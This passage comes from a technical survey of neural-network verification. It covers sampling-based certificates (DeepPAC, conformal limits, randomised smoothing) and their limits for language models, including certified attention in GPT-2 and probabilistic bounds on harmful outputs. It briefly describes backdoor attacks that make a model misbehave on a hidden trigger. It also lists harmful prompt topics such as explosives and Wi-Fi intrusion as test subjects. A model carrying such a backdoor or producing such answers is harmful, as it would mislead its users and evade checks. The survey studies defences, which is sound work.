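A pass-or-fail test discards most of what a query returns. In the example, each margin contains information about the slopes, and a method that uses the margins can locate the failure. DeepPAC, a tool by Li and colleagues, fits a linear function to the margin over each rival label and then finds that function's exact minimum.

The fit minimises $\lambda$, the largest gap between the linear function and the sampled margins. A theorem from scenario optimisation, a method for problems with infinitely many constraints, then guarantees with confidence $1-\delta$ that the gap exceeds $\lambda$ on at most a fraction $p$ of all inputs. If the linear function stays above $\lambda$ over the whole set, DeepPAC classifies the network as robust.

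Li and colleagues illustrate this on a network with two inputs between −1 and 1. For $p = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.001$ they need 2,182 samples. In terms of the margin, the fitted function is

$$22.41 - 2.80\,x_1 + 9.10\,x_2, \qquad \lambda = 9.82.$$

Its lowest value is 10.51, at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -1$. Subtracting $\lambda$ leaves 0.69, which is positive, so the network passes.

If the method fits all coefficients at once, the number of samples must be at least

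$$\frac{2}{p}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + (d+1)(c-1) + 1\right)$$

for $c$ labels. It grows in proportion to $d$, which is far better than exponential growth but still expensive. A full-size digit takes about 1.4 million samples at $p = 0.01$, and Li and colleagues ran out of memory even at $p = 0.4$.

DeepPAC therefore fits the function in stages, estimating all coefficients roughly and then refining only the largest. For ImageNet, it first gives all pixels in a 7 × 7 block the same coefficient, then splits the most important blocks over six rounds of 20,000 samples. The guarantee still holds because $\lambda$ is the only unknown once the coefficients are fixed. Another 1,582 samples are then enough to determine it for $p = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.001$, whatever $d$ is. A poor fit makes $\lambda$ large, and the tool then fails to certify the network.

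On the digit with the linear margin, DeepPAC would recover the function almost exactly and find the failing corner. But its guarantee about the network itself is no stronger than PROVERO's, since the network may differ from the fitted function by any amount on up to a fraction $p$ of the inputs. If a network fails whenever one particular pixel lies in the lowest hundred-thousandth of its range, 10,000 random samples have a 90% chance of missing the failure. An attacker who sets each pixel in turn to its lowest value finds it within 784 queries.

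DeepPAC was tested on 20 networks with up to 58 million parameters. On the 12 that classify digits, its radii mostly lay between those that ERAN proved safe and those at which an attack succeeded. The true maximum safe radius lies in that range too, so the estimates are plausible, but any of them could still be too large.

### Conformal methods: limits on the outputs

Conformal methods use random samples to set limits on a network's outputs. The basic version draws calibration inputs and gives each one a score, such as the largest distance of any output from its typical value. It then sorts the scores and uses one of the highest as the limit.

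Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, draw 8,000 calibration inputs and use the second-highest score to set limits on the outputs. With 99.7% confidence, the outputs for at least 99.9% of all inputs stay within these limits. On average, 8 of 8,000 random inputs have scores in the top 0.1%. The limits are too tight only if at most one of the 8,000 does, which has a probability of 0.3%. The method resembles DeepPAC's more than the names suggest, because, as *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) notes, the usual form of conformal prediction can be reduced to scenario optimisation.

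Hashemi and colleagues apply the method to segmentation networks, which label every pixel of an image, for example as road or pedestrian. A street scene in their tests has 691,200 pixels. If each pixel had its own guarantee with a failure probability of 0.001, these probabilities would sum to 691, and the guarantees together would give no guarantee for the whole image. A single score for all the outputs avoids this problem, but the resulting limits are wide because they treat millions of outputs as if they varied independently.

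*Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks* (NeurIPS 2025) reduces this excess width. Hashemi and colleagues train a small ReLU network to imitate the large one, compute the small network's outputs with a conventional verifier, and use conformal limits only for the difference between the two networks' outputs. However, the small network may imitate the large one poorly, and the conventional verifier runs out of memory when many pixels vary.

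The newer method takes the outputs for 4,000 random inputs, compresses them into fewer dimensions, and forms the smallest convex region that contains them all. It does this without training a second network. For each calibration input, it measures how far the true outputs lie from the nearest point in this region. A pixel counts as robust if the lower limit for its original label's score exceeds the upper limit for every other label's score.

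| Images | Parameters | Input values | Calibration samples | Share of inputs covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal scans | 5.5 million | 92,416 | 8,000 | 99.9% | 9.8 min |
| Chest X-rays | 14.8 million | 262,144 | 8,000 | 99.9% | 5.6 min |
| Street scenes (CamVid) | 12.5 million | 2.1 million | 8,000 | 99.9% | 18.3 min |
| Street scenes (Cityscapes) | 65.9 million | 6.3 million | 921 | 99% | 3.5 min |

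The fourth row uses the basic version. The experiments for the other three rows included changes to the entire image, which for CamVid means two million varying inputs.

Two tools in the 2026 verification competition offer conformal methods: NNV, which came fifth, and its successor n2v, which came eighth. NNV's developers, quoted by Ladner and colleagues, say that its conformal option scales better to larger networks and input sets but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

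All these guarantees assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration inputs, but an attacker's inputs do not. For the digit with the linear margin, the margin would seem to stay between about 0.7 and 1.3 based on 8,000 random images, but its true range is −2.92 to 4.92.

### Randomised smoothing: from a vote to a radius

Randomised smoothing uses random samples to get a guarantee that does hold against an attacker, but it has to replace the network with a new classifier. The new classifier returns the label that the original network most often gives to noisy copies of the input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, certify an image as follows:

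1. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every input value, and query the original network on the result. Do this 100 times and take the most frequent label.
2. Query the network on another 100,000 noisy copies and count how often this label appears.
3. From the count, compute a lower limit $p_A$ on the label's true probability, with 99.9% confidence.
4. If $p_A$ is above 1/2, return the label together with the radius
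$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$
Otherwise, return no answer.

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, a normally distributed value has a 99% probability of being less than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.99) = 2.33$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.99$, the radius is 1.16 in straight-line distance.

Suppose the original network separates two labels by a flat boundary. If 99% of the noisy copies of an input lie on the correct side, the input must be 2.33 standard deviations from the boundary, which is a distance of 1.16 when the standard deviation is 0.5. Moving the input that far towards the boundary puts half of the copies on the wrong side and ties the majority vote. Cohen and colleagues prove that no other arrangement of the failing 1% lets an attacker overturn the vote with a smaller change.

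Smoothing thus provides a known limit on steepness, which other black-box methods lack. If $P(x)$ is the probability of the winning label, $\Phi^{-1}(P(x))$ has a Lipschitz constant of $1/\sigma$ in the ℓ2 norm for any original network. Evaluating the smoothed classifier at one point is therefore enough to certify a radius around it, although this takes about 100,000 queries to the network.

The method is also correct for the digit whose margin is linear. Noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ is strong enough to expose the harmful direction, and 7.7% of the noisy copies fail. The radius is therefore at most 0.71, which is exactly the distance to the nearest failure.

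### What smoothing certifies, and at what cost

The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier. The original network may misclassify even the unaltered image without noticeably affecting the vote. For a 224 × 224 colour photograph and $\sigma = 0.5$, the noisy copies lie about $0.5 \times \sqrt{150{,}528} = 194$ from the original. The certified radius is 1.16, so practically none of the 100,000 queries falls inside the certified region.

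An owner who wants the guarantee therefore has to use the smoothed classifier, which needs many queries for every prediction. Cohen and colleagues report that a prediction on ImageNet with 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds, and that the classifier returned no answer for 12% of the images. With 10,000 copies, it returned no answer for 1%. Certifying an image took 110 seconds. The original network must also be trained to recognise noisy images, because ordinary training does not include any.

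Their results for ImageNet were:

| ℓ2 radius | $\sigma$ | Correct on unaltered images | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

The third row can't be right as printed. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, $p_A$ is only 0.99993, and the radius is $3.81\,\sigma$. For $\sigma = 0.5$ the radius is 1.91, which is less than 2. The certified share probably belongs to $\sigma = 1$.

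This ceiling comes from the zero-failure bound, and more samples raise it very slowly. Even for a network that never fails, certifying a radius of $4\sigma$ takes about 220,000 samples, $5\sigma$ about 24 million and $6\sigma$ about 7 billion. Larger radii therefore require stronger noise, which makes the images harder to recognise. The figures date from 2019 and do not reflect later improvements in training.

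### Where the dimension returns

The formula for the radius does not contain $d$, but the radius measures straight-line (ℓ2) distance. If all 150,528 values may change, a radius of 1.16 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only $1.16 / \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 0.003$, which is less than one step on the 256-level brightness scale. The same certificate is much more useful against concentrated changes. An ℓ2 distance of 1, which is within the certified radius, is enough to change one value by 255 steps, or 100 values by 25 steps each.

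Stronger noise does not solve the problem, because certifying an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 for such a photograph with $p_A = 0.99$ would require $\sigma = 5.2$, more than five times the full range from black to white. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proves that any noise distribution that guarantees an ℓ∞ radius $r$ for every possible original network must have a typical size that grows at least in proportion to $r\sqrt{d}$ in 99% of the pixels, so the noise hides the content of large enough images. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) shows that, among types of noise that are independent in each pixel, Gaussian noise already has essentially the best possible dependence on $d$.

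It is less clear whether the ℓ2 radius also shrinks. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites an upper limit on this radius with a factor of $5/\sqrt{d}$, and concludes that the radius shrinks as $d$ grows. However, the factor multiplies the radius of a ball that contains most of the noise. For Gaussian noise, that ball's radius grows like $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, so the limit is about $5\sigma$ whenever $d is large. The ℓ2 radius then shrinks only if larger images require weaker noise in each pixel. Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images can instead tolerate stronger noise, because the content of a high-resolution image remains recognisable under it.

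The impossibility result of Blum and colleagues concerns noise that must work for every network, so it might not apply to a network with a suitable structure. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) proposes smoothing in a low-dimensional space. If a classifier first reduces the image to a few important features, changes that leave those features untouched cannot affect the label. The certified region can then extend much further in the directions the classifier ignores, but it remains small in the directions it uses.

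### Do these results deserve the name verification?

The four methods use the word "probability" for two different things. One is the share of inputs that the guarantee covers, and the other is the confidence that the random samples were not misleading. These are typical settings from the experiments:

| Method | Inputs covered | Confidence | Network | Queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROVERO | all but 0.2% | 99% | VGG16, 15 million hidden units | about 700,000 |
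| DeepPAC | all but 1% | 99.9% | digit networks, up to 1.7 million parameters | 10,000 or more per radius tried |
| Conformal | all but 0.1% | 99.7% | segmentation, up to 15 million parameters | 12,000 |
| Smoothing | every input within the radius, for the smoothed classifier | 99.9% | ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 100,100 |

Baluta and colleagues call their approach quantitative verification and its answers sound, because probability theory limits how often an answer can be wrong, and the user can set that limit as low as desired. Ordinary testing gives no such limit. They also point out that many real requirements are about frequencies. For example, some researchers have proposed that safety standards for self-driving cars set a maximum failure rate for the system that recognises objects. For a network that uses randomness, a yes-or-no answer may not be possible.

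The objection is that verification means a proof for every input, while a bound on the failure rate still allows an adversarial example next to every image. The terminology can hide this. Hashemi and colleagues define a pixel as robust if its label stays the same under all allowed perturbations, but they label pixels "robust" based on limits that cover 99.9% of random perturbations. Li and colleagues are more careful, conceding that their fitted function is not a strictly sound bound on the network and claiming soundness only for the weaker property they define.

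Both sides can agree on what the mathematics proves, so the dispute is largely about which property the user needs. If the inputs arise naturally and the test distribution resembles the real one, a failure rate of one in a billion may be all anyone needs, and PROVERO's kind of answer can verify it. If an attacker chooses the inputs, the failure rate is the wrong property, and greater confidence in it does not help. Smoothing addresses this case because its guarantee covers every change to the input within the radius, and the remaining 0.1% is only the chance that the random samples were misleading. Of the four methods, smoothing has the best claim to be called verification, provided that the owner uses the smoothed classifier.

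SobolBox has a weaker claim than any of them, because its evenly spread points are not random samples and give no calculated confidence.

The competition's scoring does not separate these cases. An accepted proof earns 10 points and an exposed error loses 150, so claiming a proof raises a tool's score on average if the chance of exposure is below 1 in 16. A tool could therefore gain points with far less certainty than any of the four methods provides.

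## How far has verification come with language models?

Language models face both barriers, because they have billions of weights and read long inputs. Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models*, argued that research should therefore focus on black-box methods. They say these models commonly have more than 10 billion parameters, and expect white-box verifiers, which take the parameters as input, not to work well at that size. Private weights and the many kinds of nonlinear function in transformers are further obstacles for white-box methods. Huang and Ruan had already used the black-box approach in their work on DeepGO.

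Huang and colleagues also point out that a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, unlike the networks in most verification research. The model reads the prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The randomness enters when a program then draws one of these tokens at random, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probabilities are a fixed function of the prompt, so a verifier can still prove claims about them, for example that a certain token always remains the most likely.

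### No slope between tokens

Global optimisation needs a distance between inputs and a limit on how fast the output changes with that distance. Text has no useful version of either. The numbers that identify tokens are arbitrary, so tokens 4,000 and 4,001 may be unrelated words. We could instead count the tokens in which two prompts differ, but replacing one token, such as "now" with "not", can move the output across its full range. If the margin ranges from −1 to 1, $K$ has to be 2 per changed token. A query that returns a margin of 0.9 then rules out failures only at distances below 0.45, and different prompts are always at least 1 apart.

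The number of prompts up to a given length is finite, so a verifier could in principle test them all. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. At a million queries per second, testing every two-token prompt would take 42 minutes, and testing every three-token prompt would take four years. There are about $10^{47}$ ten-token prompts.

Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) state in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that, in the worst case, the number of queries any sound black-box verifier needs grows in proportion to the number of strings if the property must hold for every string up to a certain length. As with images, a model that misbehaves only on an untested input would give the same answers in every test as a model that never misbehaves.

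The bound does not apply to a verifier that knows something about the model's structure, or to one that accepts a small probability of error. A model that fails on very few prompts is a realistic possibility. Huang and colleagues list backdoor attacks as a known threat. In these attacks, someone tampers with a model so that it misbehaves when a chosen trigger appears in the prompt.

Testing every prompt is practical when the set is small enough. If a user may swap each of ten words for any of four synonyms, there are $5^{10}$, or about 9.8 million, versions of the prompt, but with twenty such words there are about 95 trillion.

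Agarwal and colleagues conclude that verification needs structured input sets, such as all strings that match a given pattern. They propose approximating the transformer by a weighted automaton, a finite-state machine that classical algorithms can check. To build the automaton, their procedure records the transformer's output for every combination of a prefix and a suffix, each up to some maximum length. With GPT-2's vocabulary and a maximum length of two tokens, this table has about $6 \times 10^{18}$ entries, so the procedure runs into the same combinatorial explosion it was meant to avoid.

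The theory also covers only a single attention layer. It rewrites attention as a recurrent calculation that processes the text token by token, but from the first step this calculation uses a vector computed from the last token. A network that processes text from left to right would not have that vector until it reached the last token.

### From tokens to embeddings

A language model's first layer replaces each token with a vector, called its embedding. A verifier can treat these vectors as the inputs and let their values vary continuously, so that the model's output has slopes again. But GPT-2 uses 768 numbers per token, so a prompt of 100 tokens has 76,800 inputs, and a grid with ten values for each has $10^{76{,}800}$ points. Outsiders also can't normally use this approach, because online services usually accept text but not vectors.

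Finding a usable $K$ is also difficult, since standard attention has no Lipschitz constant for unbounded inputs. Designers could train a model to have a small constant, but Agarwal and colleagues argue that this spreads attention too evenly for the model to pick out the few tokens that matter for a task. The certified radii would also still be small.

Most vectors also do not correspond to any text. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *NLP verification*, call this the embedding gap. Their example is a chatbot that must recognise when a user asks whether it is human, because proposed laws would require an honest answer. Users can ask this in many ways. A verifier can prove that a classifier gives the same answer for every vector in a region around one such question, but that region may contain few or no other questions.

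Casadio and colleagues found that a small ball around a sentence is easy to verify but contains hardly any other sentences, and that enlarging the ball to include more makes it harder to verify. They instead reworded a sentence in several ways, embedded all the versions, and enclosed them in a box rotated to fit tightly. These boxes were easier to verify than the balls and more likely to contain new rewordings, partly because of their size and partly because of their shape. Training the classifier on the worst points that an attack found inside such boxes made it easier still to verify.

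A verified region can also contain sentences that do not belong there. In one example, a user says that they like chatting to humans and asks if the chatbot is one. A language model asked to rephrase this produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the chatbot is human. If the embedding places this sentence in the verified region, the proof guarantees that the network will wrongly treat it as if it did.

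In the yearly verification competition's safeNLP benchmark, an embedding function outside the verified network turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The verifier analyses only the classifier that takes these numbers as input, which has about 4,000 parameters. The perfect score of α,β-CROWN on safeNLP in 2026 is therefore evidence about small classifiers. It does not show whether the much larger model that produces the embeddings treats similar sentences alike.

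It is also hard to tell which sentences a safeNLP proof covers, because nobody can reliably turn a vector back into a sentence. An engineer can embed a particular sentence and check whether its vector lies in the verified region, but running the classifier on that sentence would show how it is classified anyway.

### Certified attention in GPT-2

Methods that use a network's weights have meanwhile been applied to the smaller language models. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), Zhang, Huang and colleagues, a different team from the one behind DeepAgn, analysed the small version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. They know of no earlier end-to-end verification of a model this large. The 2023 survey took 10 billion parameters as typical, about 80 times the size of this model.

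Zhang and colleagues mainly study attention heads, the units that carry out attention. A head scores every token it can draw on, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out what the parts of a network do, often describe a head by the token that gets the most weight, usually based on individual inputs. Zhang and colleagues try to prove that the same token still gets the most weight when every number in every embedding may change by up to $r$.

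In the first layer, a score is a product of two vectors that each depend linearly on the embeddings, apart from a rescaling step in some models. The lead of a rival token over the top token is therefore a quadratic function

$$\Delta(\alpha) = c + \sum_k a_k \alpha_k + \sum_{k,l} H_{kl}\,\alpha_k \alpha_l,$$

where each $\alpha_k$ lies between −1 and 1 and describes the change in one input as a fraction of $r$. Since $\alpha_k^2$ is never negative, the lead is at most

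$$c + \sum_k |a_k| + \sum_k \max(0, H_{kk}) + 2\sum_{k<l} |H_{kl}|.$$

For $\Delta = -1 + 0.3\,\alpha_1 - 0.5\,\alpha_1^2 + 0.4\,\alpha_1\alpha_2$, this gives $-1 + 0.3 + 0 + 0.4 = -0.3$, so the rival can never score higher. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the verifier does not need to bound it for this property. CROWN's linear bounds lose part of the relationship between the two vectors.

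The table shows how often each method certified that the result stays the same. The share of cases in which an attack found no failure is an upper limit on what any sound method can certify.

| Model and part | What must not change | $r$ | Certified | No failure found | CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny, second layer | token with most attention | 0.002 | 92.5% | 95.0% | 51.2% |
| GPT-2 small, first layer | token with most attention | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% | 43.5% |
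| GPT-2 small, second layer | token with most attention | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% | 0.2% |
| GPT-2 medium, second layer | token with most attention | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% | 0.8% |
| BERT-tiny, whole model | sentiment label | 0.002 | 95.0% | 98.0% | not comparable |
| GPT-2 small, whole model | next token, among 20 candidates | 0.002 | 90.0% | 90.0% | no result |

The method outperforms CROWN by a large margin, but its rates in GPT-2's second layer are well below the upper limit. The inputs in those tests were only eight tokens long. Verifying GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, took about 45 minutes per input.

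The last row covers 50 prompts. For 45 of them, the most likely next token stayed ahead of the other leading candidates. When the team included the remaining 50,237 tokens of the vocabulary, this held for only 20 prompts (40%). They attribute the drop to a conservative bound on the unlikely tokens.

These results are weaker than they appear. By Zhang and colleagues' own calibration, a radius of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the certified region around a prompt contains no other prompt. The certificate covers small numerical disturbances of the embeddings but not any change of wording, and they say that analysing discrete tokens is outside the scope of their work.

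Not all the certificates are proofs either. Beyond the first layer, the method replaces the preceding layers with a linear approximation, whose error it must bound. A formula gives a valid bound, but the reported results use an estimate from samples, multiplied by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. On a small test transformer, the estimate was at most 1.33% of the formula's value, so using the formula would probably lower the rates considerably. The paper calls all its certified results sound, and attacks found no counterexample in 450 combinations of input and radius. But the results for deeper layers and whole models depend on an estimate, much as DeepAgn's do.

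The first-layer results do not have this weakness, and they can add to what researchers learn from single inputs. Earlier work had identified two heads in GPT-2's first layer that attend to a repeated name. Zhang and colleagues tested both heads on 60 prompts with a repeated name, using $r = 0.0005$. They certified one head's behaviour on all 60 prompts and the other's on only one. This difference was partly visible without verification, although they describe it as invisible, because the second head attended to the repeated name in only 36 of the 60 unaltered prompts.

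In another test on BERT-tiny, they allowed much larger changes but only in a few directions. They took five paraphrases of equal length and let the embeddings vary within a set spanned by all five, up to 3,500 times as wide as the earlier region. Across three groups of paraphrases, they certified the top token in 43% to 57% of cases for one first-layer head and 0% to 57% for the other. Five numbers describe a point in this set, so it is also small enough for a global search if the tester can submit embeddings.

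### Tighter bounds on softmax

Many properties depend on the attention weights, and to check these a verifier has to bound softmax. Earlier steps often give only an interval for each attention score. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) shows how to get the best possible bound from these intervals.

If three tokens have scores between 0 and 0.693, the exponentials in the softmax formula lie between 1 and 2, and each weight lies between 0.2 and 0.5. We want the lowest possible weighted average of the values 0, 2 and 3. Minimising each term separately gives a lower bound of $0.2 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 3 = 1$. Requiring the weights to add up to 1 raises the bound to 1.2. The exact minimum is 1.25, which occurs when the first token has its highest score and the other two have their lowest.

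If we sort the tokens in increasing order of value, the exact minimum is always reached when those before some cut-off have their highest score and the rest have their lowest. For $n$ tokens, the verifier therefore has to check only $n+1$ cut-offs instead of $2^n$ combinations of extreme scores. No method that uses only the intervals can give a tighter bound, because some permitted combination of scores attains this minimum. A tighter bound has to use the fact that the scores depend on the same input and cannot all reach their extremes together.

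Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi tested the method on small image classifiers that treat patches of an image as tokens. For a network that tells zeros from ones using 16 patches, with pixel changes of up to 0.03, the method certified 77.8% of correctly classified images, compared with 20.3% for CROWN. For all ten digits and changes of up to 0.02, it certified 12.9%, compared with 3.3% for CROWN. For a complete transformer block on pictures of clothing, with the same limit, it certified 14.0%, compared with 5.6%.

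*Scaling the formal verification of neural networks with black-box methods and global optimisation* reports no results for language models. In tests with artificial scores, the new bounds were tighter than an earlier method's at every length, but neither method certified any case with 32 or more tokens, and most useful prompts are longer than 32 tokens.

### Rewordings, one layer at a time

A verifier needs much larger sets to cover actual changes of wording. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) uses such sets but analyses only one layer at a time. It verifies the stand-ins that interpretability researchers build for parts of a language model. One common kind, the sparse autoencoder, reconstructs a layer's vector from a small number of active "features", each with a readable label. The property being verified is that every number in the stand-in's output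 is within $\delta$ of the corresponding number in the original output.

For each sentence, they choose a target word and replace earlier words with synonyms. They run the model on every version, record the target word's vector at the layer in question, and enclose these vectors in a box. An attack then finds a lower bound on the largest difference within the box, and a verifier proves an upper bound. The result is a range for $\delta$ rather than a success rate.

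For layer 1 of GPT-2, they proved a typical $\delta$ below 1, about as large as the differences that rewording causes in the model's own vectors. The bounds get worse in later layers. Loose verification is only part of the reason, because the differences that attacks find also grow. At layer 6, Ladner and Althoff also tested boxes with the same radius for all sentences:

| Radius of the box | Median proved $\delta$, original stand-in | Median proved $\delta$, after verification-aware training |
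|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 | 30 |
| 0.05 | 68 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 95 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 18,102 |

The special training, which penalises the size of the verifier's output set, helps at every radius except the smallest. But at a radius of 0.5, neither bound is useful in practice. The boxes from actual rewordings had a median radius of 0.69 at this layer, measured in their widest direction. They are narrower in other directions, and the training reduced the proved bound for these boxes by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of a sentence's 20 strongest features provably stayed among the top 20.

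Because the analysis covers one layer at a time, it also works for larger models. The largest stand-in, for Llama 3.2 1B (1.2 billion parameters), has 131,072 features, of which 32 are active at once. At layer 1, the median $\delta$ was between 0.055 and 0.225 when one word was replaced with a synonym. When another language model rephrased the whole sentence, the median was between 0.187 and 1.935, and the verifier could not tell for almost all features whether they would be active.

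The boxes come from recorded examples, so nobody has proved that they contain the vectors for every permitted rewording. To verify a whole model, Ladner and Althoff want to prove that each layer's outputs fit into the next layer's box. They have not done this yet. At layer 6 of GPT-2, for instance, the box is about five times too small.

Even a better verifier cannot prove that a model is robust when it is not. Replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's most likely next token in 21% of cases, so the robustness property is false for those sentences.

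### The probability of a harmful answer

The remaining approach leaves the prompt unchanged and studies the random choice of tokens. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) look for bounds on the probability $p$ that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. A separate checker classifies answers as harmful or not. In three of their four experiments, the checker is a list of three forbidden terms.

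All possible answers form a tree in which each branch adds a token, and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities along its path. Suppose the model has a probability of 0.01 of starting with a certain token, and then a probability of 0.02 of continuing with a forbidden word. This path alone means that $p$ is at least 0.0002, because an answer containing the forbidden word is harmful however it continues. Each further harmful path adds to the bound. The search doesn't have to explore the whole tree, and the bound is valid no matter how the search chooses its paths.

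The method needs the exact probabilities of the next token, which many online services do not provide in full. It also uses the model's internal activations to find promising paths. Nazeri and colleagues compute the direction in which activations differ between 64 harmful and 64 harmless example answers, and the search prioritises likely paths that point in the harmful direction. If this direction is a poor guide, the bound is lower but still correct.

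For comparison, they sampled answers at random in the ordinary way and used them to compute an upper limit on $p$ with 95% confidence. Each method could generate up to 1,000 tokens. The table shows results for sampling from the 20 most likely tokens at each step, at temperature 1, which leaves the model's relative probabilities unchanged.

| Model | Subject of the prompt | Proved lower bound | Upper limit from sampling |
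|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | ingredients of an explosive | $3.1 \times 10^{-14}$ | 0.284 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | ingredients of an explosive | $4.1 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.052 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi | $4.3 \times 10^{-8}$ | 0.092 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | robbing a bank | $1.8 \times 10^{-8}$ | 0.119 |

In every row, the upper limit is more than 100,000 times the lower bound. The upper limit is so high because 1,000 tokens are enough for only a few complete answers. The limit of 0.284 corresponds to about eleven answers, none of them harmful, and about 3,700 such answers would lower it to 0.001. Across all settings, the proved lower bounds range from zero to $1.3 \times 10^{-6}$.

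A lower bound on harm proves that a model can give harmful answers and sets a minimum for how often it does. This makes the method a form of falsification, and it cannot certify that a model is safe. The bound also depends on how the checker defines harm. In the Wi-Fi experiment, one of the answers counted as harmful warns that hacking is illegal and then names Scapy, a general-purpose networking library.

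In its second phase, the printed algorithm also leaves a harmful answer in the tree after counting it, so it could extend that answer and count its probability again. The lower bound is sound only if the implementation prevents this.

The same tree could in principle provide a proved upper bound on $p$, which a safety certificate needs. Every finished answer that the checker accepts as harmless reduces the probability left for harmful ones. To prove that $p$ is below 5%, the search would have to find harmless answers with a total probability of more than 95%. This may be feasible for a prompt that almost always gets the same short reply. For answers of 128 tokens, the maximum length in these experiments, the probability is usually spread over far too many texts to search.
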